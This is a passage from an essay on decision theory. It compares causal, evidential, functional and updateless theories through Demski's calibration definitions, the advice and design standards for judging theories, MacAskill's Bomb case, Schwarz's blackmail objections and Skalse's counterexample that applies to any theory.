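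Demski therefore defines a *decision procedure* as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. A *decision problem* is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, perhaps with an element of chance. It may run the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't inspect the procedure's code. Transparent Newcomb can be written as a function of this kind:

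1. Run the procedure at the decision-point of someone who sees a full box.
2. If it takes only the large box, put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise leave it empty.
3. Run the procedure again at the decision-point of someone who sees what the box really contains.
4. Return the resulting world and the money the agent wins.

This function can calculate what any procedure earns. In the smoking lesion problem, it randomly decides whether the agent has the lesion, runs her procedure at a decision-point that includes the published figures, and then randomly decides whether she gets cancer, using the rate for people with or without the lesion. The procedure receives the same decision-point in either case, so people with the lesion smoke as often as people without it. The function still runs, but the resulting world doesn't match the figures in the decision-point.

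This also explains the tickle defence. The lesion can affect the output only by changing the decision-point, for instance by adding an urge. So if an agent knows her decision-point, her action gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

### Two kinds of calibration

Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs in the problem's decision-points match what happens when the procedure is run on it. *Coherent Care* gives two definitions, which differ in the occasions they count.

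For *observation calibration*, each decision-point corresponds to an observation, and the agent acts on that observation alone. If she observes o, her credence in any proposition X must equal P(X | o), the true probability of X in the worlds where o happens. If o never happens, the definition places no requirement on her beliefs.

*Subjective-state calibration* instead requires the agent's credences to match the true probabilities in the runs where the function consults the procedure at a given state of belief. These include runs where it does so only because a predictor is imagining the agent in that state.

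| Problem and procedure | Observation calibration | Subjective-state calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion, follower of CDT | Fails | Fails |
| Transparent Newcomb, one-boxer | Holds | Holds |
| Transparent Newcomb, two-boxer | Holds | Fails |

The definitions classify the two-boxer differently because the predictor imagines her looking at a full box. She never sees one, so observation calibration places no requirement on her beliefs in that situation. But the predictor consults her procedure at a decision-point where she is certain that the million is there, and the box is empty in every run of the problem. Under subjective-state calibration, her certainty counts as a false belief.

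Demski suggests repairing the problem by letting the agent know only that the box *appears* to be full. The agent must then have a calibrated credence that the predictor is imagining her. For a two-boxer, this credence is 1, since she sees a full box only in the predictor's imagination. A one-boxer sees a full box once in the predictor's imagination and once in reality, so her credence is one half if both occasions count equally. Both credences are far above one in a thousand, the threshold at which a follower of CDT who cares about the real winnings should take only the large box. So subjective-state calibration gives CDT enough information to reach the same answer as UDT.

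Subjective-state calibration also makes credences depend on what a predictor imagines. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and on every dry day a predictor imagines you looking out at rain but does nothing as a result. Subjective-state calibration requires you to think it only 50% likely to be raining when you seem to see rain. Under observation calibration, you can be certain it is raining, because only the days when you really see rain count. Demski dislikes that subjective-state calibration also has to build in a view about how to count repeated occurrences of the same state of belief.

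Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. One can reinterpret almost any problem with subjective-state calibration as one with observation calibration, but going the other way appears to restrict what predictors can do. Demski might still be persuaded that the two are equivalent. If you also judge procedures by their average payoff, one-boxing wins in transparent Newcomb, and UDT finds the best procedure for any observation-calibrated problem.

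But UDT needs to know how likely each observation was beforehand, and the decision-point may not include this. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, paying gains $4,950 on average. If heads had only one chance in a thousand, paying would lose 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = $89.90 on average. After learning that the coin landed tails, an agent is certain of tails in both cases. Unless her beliefs also include how likely heads was, no procedure can give the better answer in both. Demski accepts this as a drawback of UDT. CDT and EDT don't need these earlier probabilities, though CDT does need information about causes.

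### Options that a calibrated agent never takes

An agent with calibrated beliefs about herself gives probability zero to any action she never takes, so that action's expected value is undefined under EDT. Demski considers three remedies.

One option is to ignore such actions, as Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT does. Whoever writes the problem can then force any choice on the agent, and Demski considers this a real defect. Even a calibrated agent can get stuck with a mistaken belief. If everyone refrains from smoking because they think it is a sign of cancer, there are no smokers whose health could show that they are wrong.

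Demski is more hopeful about giving every action a small chance of happening by accident, which works well in the smoking lesion problem. If a few people smoke by accident, whether or not they have the lesion, half of them die, the same proportion as among everyone else, so EDT recommends smoking.

In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how the accidents happen, as it did when the agent's hand might slip. Suppose a procedure takes one box 99% of the time and both by accident otherwise. The function runs it once for the prediction and again for the choice. If accidents in the two runs are independent, the box is full 99% of the time whichever act the agent performs, so EDT recommends two-boxing. If the predictor foresees the accidents, the box is always empty when the agent takes both, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Demski's function therefore has to specify whether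 the predictor foresees them.

The remaining suggestion is to require calibration for everything except the probabilities of actions. The agent's beliefs about what follows from each action would still have to match the facts. But if nobody ever performs a particular action, there are no cases for the agent's beliefs about its consequences to match.

### Should theories advise people who don't know themselves?

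The philosopher David Lewis would have rejected calibration as a requirement. He granted that the tickle defence shows that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who fall short of that. In a passage quoted in *Coherent Care*, he asks, "May we not ask what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent". Demski replies that this makes sense if a theory is meant to give advice, since an adviser has to take people as they are, but that someone designing an agent has no reason to deliberately build in flaws.

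Isaacs and Levinstein give Lewis's side more support. They point out that nobody is certain of all her own beliefs, desires and options, so a theory that applied only to people with perfect self-knowledge would not apply to any decision an ordinary person has ever made. People can be uncertain even about their options. In their example, a man thinks he can pick up $100 from the pavement, but when he bends down he puts his back out and spends three days in hospital without the money.

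Schwarz goes further in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* and holds that you face Newcomb's problem as long as you believe that someone has predicted your choice. On this view, Shafir and Tversky's participants arguably faced it, even though the program said to have predicted their choices didn't exist. By Demski's standard, their problem was miscalibrated, because the success rates they heard were fictitious.

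Both standards seem useful, for different purposes. We can ask what someone should do given false beliefs, and the participants needed an answer to that. But leaving with less money than they expected would be poor evidence against the theory they followed, because they had relied on false figures. Demski needs calibration mainly for judging theories by their followers' results. Whether a theory deserves credit or blame when its followers don't fit a problem is a separate question.

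Demski concedes that calibration is unrealistic, because agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that they will ever become calibrated. Demski would give up the requirement only for a guarantee about when an agent's experience can correct its beliefs about the problem. Someone who can't inspect her desires may still learn from experience that she smokes whenever she can, and Demski thinks this kind of learning is enough for the tickle defence. *Coherent Care* does not develop such a guarantee, and treats calibration as a simplified substitute.

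### Which problem is defective?

Demski developed these definitions partly to explain an intuition that transparent Newcomb is well-defined and the smoking lesion is not. Some readers have the opposite intuition. The correlation in the smoking lesion is imperfect, so a person with the lesion can resist the urge to smoke without contradicting the setup. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, taking both boxes after seeing that the large box is full would contradict the setup, so these readers would not count it as an option.

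Demski asks whether the problem's figures would remain true whatever decision procedure the agent used, while the other side asks whether each act is consistent with the description. Transparent Newcomb passes Demski's test, at least under observation calibration, but fails the other. The smoking lesion fails Demski's test but passes the other. Either problem can be changed to pass both. If the predictor in Transparent Newcomb is right only 99% of the time, an agent can see a full box and still take both boxes without contradicting the description. If the agents in the smoking lesion are Demski's robots, which can't tell what they want, the statistics about smoking are true.

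## Should a theory be judged on situations its followers never reach?

In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, no two-boxer sees a full box. If the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is infallible, nobody who would refuse to pay her reaches the city. A decision theory still gives advice about these situations, and people disagree about whether that advice should count for or against the theory.

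People who disagree about this want different things from a decision theory. On the *advice standard*, a theory tells someone what to do in the situation she is in, and it is wrong if it recommends an act that is worse for her than another she could perform. On the *design standard*, a theory is something you might build into an agent, and you judge it by how well such agents do overall. Keeping its followers out of a bad situation then counts in a theory's favor, even if it does so by making them willing to act against their own interests there.

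### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Demski's motto is the title of Nate Soares's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), which defends the design standard. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky developed FDT. Soares is answering an anonymous correspondent who had read an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) and suspected that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, so that it doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them.

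Soares replies that every decision involves contradictions, because a full description of a deterministic program rules out every action but one. The programmer intends this, and makes the program compare actions so that outputting a worse one would be a contradiction.

One version of the choice between $1 and $100 stipulates that the agent takes the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain. This is true of a follower of EDT, who takes the $1. A follower of CDT would take the $100 without any cosmic ray, so the stipulation is false of her and nobody can put her in this problem. Soares counts this in favour of CDT.

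In XOR blackmail, the letter is always true, so an owner who would refuse to pay never receives it when her house has no termites. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". To decide whether to send the letter to a termite-free house, the blackmailer has to imagine her receiving it, and he doesn't send it because he sees that she would refuse.

Under the motto, an agent gets no credit for making good outcomes inconsistent. A two-boxer does this in transparent Newcomb, because her willingness to take both boxes makes it impossible for her to find the million. So to apply the design standard, we need to know what happens to her instead, not just that she doesn't fit the situation described.

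### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher Will MacAskill tests FDT with a case called Bomb in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb there if and only if she predicted you would take the right-hand box. She left a note saying she had predicted you would take the right-hand box. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or anyone else.

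Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the bomb, because if your decision procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box. MacAskill thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the basic principle that if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most.

Taking the left-hand box doesn't violate the setup, since the predictor can be wrong. FDT therefore makes the bad outcome very unlikely, but not inconsistent with the setup. Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. Someone who would take the left-hand box even with a bomb in it faces a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, so her expected loss is D/10²⁴. Someone who would take the right-hand box loses almost exactly $100. The first policy is better unless D is more than 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion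 trillion dollars.

This calculation assumes that the predictor simulated you looking at a bomb, which MacAskill's wording doesn't specify. Wei Dai, who originated UDT, pointed this out in a comment. If the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box. A real bomb would then show that the predictor had made one of her rare mistakes, and UDT would also recommend paying the $100. A later version of Bomb, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), removes the ambiguity by having the predictor consider what you would do on seeing the bomb.

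FDT's defenders reply that MacAskill has picked out the one case in a trillion trillion where their policy does badly. Demski compares the objection to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, says it is like calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski adds that a decision problem should always specify how agents end up in it. In Bomb, this process includes the predictor's error rate, so we should judge a policy by how it does across everyone who goes through the process.

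The gambler and the passengers can no longer avoid their losses, but you can still walk away from the bomb for $100. Vaniver describes a bet that is a closer comparison because the loser still has a choice. A predictor offers to toss a fair coin. If you lose, she asks you for $1. If you win, she pays you $2, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. People who would pay gain 50 cents on average, while people who would refuse gain nothing. But Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your dollar once you have lost, and that the hitchhiker should not pay once he reaches the city. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject the principle, or at least restrict it.

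A third commenter thinks Bomb is persuasive because we have trouble reasoning about tiny risks of terrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's advice less horrifying, but following it still means paying $1,000 when you could have paid $100. A critic who accepts the advice standard will object to that too, because the odds are about how likely people are to end up in this situation, and you are already in it.

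### What counts as doing better?

Schwarz makes the same objection with a less exotic case. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. The blackmailer is very good at foreseeing who will pay, but not infallible. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because you "are being blackmailed" and can't choose not to be.

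The blackmailer's reliability matters more than this suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar case in which paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11%, it loses $1,100, so FDT recommends paying. (They print 0.11% as 0.011%, which would give a loss of only $110.) In Schwarz's case, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

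Schwarz distinguishes two ways to measure success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, followers of CDT do far better because they lose only $1. If we also count how often people end up facing him, followers of FDT may do better. Schwarz thinks the second measure suits an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but doesn't accept it as a test of which choice is rational. A commenter objected that the situations where CDT wins are impossible, or at least less likely than those where FDT wins. Schwarz replied that they are possible because the predictors can err, and that a better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however those problems came about. Schwarz admitted having no proof that this test is better.

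Even the engineer has other ways to defeat a blackmailer. If someone is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT tells her to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. If two people in a prisoner's dilemma care about each other, CDT can tell them to cooperate. Schwarz would build an agent with motives like these. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he expects it to do well because predictors like the one in that problem hardly ever occur in a world like ours.

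The design standard's answer can also depend on whether the engineer is designing one agent or everyone who follows the theory. In another of Schwarz's cases, having children would make your life miserable, but you would still much rather live miserably than never have existed. Your father probably faced the same choice, and he followed FDT. Put a good life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and never existing at 0. If FDT recommended against children, there is some chance q that you would never have existed, so FDT values that recommendation at 100(1 − q). It therefore recommends having children whenever q is above 40%. An engineer choosing a theory for your whole family should agree, but one choosing only for you should not, because your father has already had you and your design can't change that.

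Yudkowsky objects to judging a theory by how its individual decisions look. Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined a million people playing a version of Newcomb's problem in which they open the large box before deciding whether to take the visible $1,000. Ten thousand of them find a million dollars, and 9,900 of those leave the $1,000 behind. Gibbard and Harper call those 9,900 irrational. Yudkowsky replies that if you reject a new theory whenever it disagrees with your present one about a particular choice, you can never change theories. His warning is fair, but it doesn't show that theories should be judged by results across many people. A supporter of the advice standard can accept that the 9,900 belong to a lucky type and still think that each of them would have done better to take the $1,000.

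### One standard for acts and another for policies

MacAskill suggests that both sides may be right about different things. A *criterion of rightness* determines which acts are right, while a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing them. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but players choose their moves by rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill would judge everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its causal consequences. On this view, it could be right to be someone who resists blackmail and cooperates with others, even though a particular refusal or act of cooperation is a mistake.

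These judgements don't contradict each other, because they are about different things, but an agent may find it hard to follow both. If she asks what to do after losing Vaniver's bet, she learns that she should keep her dollar and also that she should be someone who pays.

Demski objects that good advice should not set one of an agent's decisions against another, just as the parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes. In Vaniver's bet, the person who refuses after losing saves $1, but her readiness to refuse would have cost her $2 if she had won. Demski thinks the best procedure should choose the best policies, and the best policies should choose the best acts. Demski also points out that followers of CDT or EDT who could choose a procedure for later problems would often switch to FDT, whereas followers of FDT would keep their theory.

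Demski's objection is persuasive if the loser of the bet still cares about what would have happened had she won. Soares's correspondent thought she didn't have to, and suggested that anyone who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Dai similarly notes that UDT cannot represent someone who cares only about herself and not her copies. Such a person might have promised herself, before seeing the boxes, to take the left-hand one even if it held a bomb. But if she made no such promise, Dai doesn't know how to show that paying the $100 is irrational, unless her values are somehow mistaken. So the objection depends on what makes decisions in different possible situations the decisions of one agent with one set of aims.

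MacAskill's compromise also depends on when you assess a disposition, because a causal assessment supports resisting blackmail only if it takes place early enough. Soares describes a researcher who has copied an AI system's original code. He can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can still rewrite itself, but the researcher bases his prediction on the old copy. Under CDT, becoming an agent that refuses to pay could not deter him now, and would cost the system an extra $50 million if he released the virus. CDT therefore recommends remaining an agent that pays, and the researcher releases the virus. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, so the researcher would not release it.

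### Which problems are fair tests?

The design standard does not favour FDT in every world. Schwarz imagines someone who gives followers of FDT only bad options, and MacAskill imagines a world that burns them at the stake. An engineer who expected either situation would not build an agent that follows FDT. Defenders of FDT answer that these tests are unfair, like a test in which a predictor rewards anyone who always picks the alphabetically first option.

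Yudkowsky tries to define a fair problem. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if the rules that produce the outcome depend on nothing about the agent except her choice. They may use a forecast of that choice, but not her age, genes or reasoning. Everyone who makes the same choice then faces the same prospects. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails this condition, because his predictor leaves the large box empty for people who decide at random.

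Even if everyone who made the same choice has done equally well, the outcome may not depend on the choice alone. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If everyone who has tried B happens to have the first genotype, the choice alone will seem to determine the outcome. But a person with the second genotype who knows the facts should take B.

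Yudkowsky contrasts these problems with *action-determined* ones, where the outcome can depend on what the agent has already done but not on a forecast. CDT gets the best available results in action-determined problems, so a causal theorist might regard only those as fair. Yudkowsky replies that real people respond to forecasts of what we will do. A driver who is good at reading faces may leave an untrustworthy hitchhiker in the desert without caring how the hitchhiker reasons.

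Many realistic predictors don't meet Yudkowsky's condition. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If you are English, the opaque box is empty whatever you do. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend two-boxing here and counts this against it, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Several commenters answered that two-boxing is correct in this case, and they have a good argument, since an English person who takes only the opaque box gets nothing. But if they are right, FDT has an advantage over CDT only with predictors who track the choice itself.

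Yudkowsky's definition allows a problem's rules to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. In transparent Newcomb, the predictor considers what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, a decision she never faces if the predictor is perfect. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes transparent Newcomb, although Yudkowsky uses the problem to criticise CDT. Demski's definition of a problem as a function avoids this, because the function can use a procedure's output for any situation as long as it doesn't inspect the procedure's code.

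Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The wording in the version Schwarz refereed was "actual and counterfactual behavior", which would clearly include what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box. Schwarz objects that whether FDT does best in fair problems hinges on what "depends" means. A causal theorist can say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. If dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz grants that FDT wins in many fair problems on one reading, but finds that reading tailored to FDT.

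### A problem for every theory

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that no theory can do at least as well as every other in all fair problems. The counterexample applies to any theory, here called XDT. You may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. You know that whoever set up the boxes put $2,000 in the opaque one if XDT forbids taking it, and left it empty if XDT permits taking it.

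| What XDT permits | In the opaque box | XDT's followers get | Followers of some other theory get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In every row, another theory sometimes or always does better and never does worse. Skalse argues that this isn't like punishing people for their theory, because the person who fills the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends but not who will play, and the boxes contain the same amounts for everyone. A causal theorist who loses at Newcomb's problem can say that one-boxers had better options, but XDT's followers can't say that here.

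Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed a similar game, which punishes anyone who acts as a follower of FDT would. They consider it unfair to FDT and suggest comparing each theory's result in the game aimed at it. This comparison can still separate theories in Skalse's problem. When FDT is the target, its follower takes the transparent box and gets $1,000, because the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended it. When CDT is the target, it has no stable answer. If its follower expects to take the transparent box, she infers that the opaque box is full and prefers that one, but if she expects to take the opaque box, she infers that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general way to turn a problem aimed at one theory into the matching problem for another.

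Whether Yudkowsky's condition excludes Skalse's problem depends on how we work out what someone would get by acting differently. Suppose FDT is the target, so the opaque box contains $2,000. If we hold the contents fixed, as CDT does, anyone who took that box would get $2,000. The outcome then depends only on the choice, so the problem is fair and FDT loses. If we let the contents vary with FDT's output, as FDT does, most people would get $2,000 by taking the opaque box but a follower of FDT would get nothing, so the problem is unfair. The condition can't settle the dispute between CDT and FDT, because we have to take a side before we can apply it.

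The advice and design standards also conflict here. A follower of FDT can work out that the opaque box contains $2,000, but she still takes the $1,000. By MacAskill's principle, this is wrong, as is taking the bomb. Skalse considers the defence that she is right because followers of a theory that recommended the opaque box would get nothing. But followers of other theories are surely not wrong to take the $2,000, so what is rational would then depend on which theory you follow.

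Skalse thinks this defence may amount to saying that the two players face different problems. They see the same boxes and know the same rule, but a player who knows which theory she follows draws different conclusions from supposing that she takes the opaque box. If problems count as the same only when the players have the same beliefs, Skalse's argument fails. So do some comparisons based on Newcomb's problem, because followers of EDT and CDT who know their own theories can each predict their own choice and infer from it what is in the large box.
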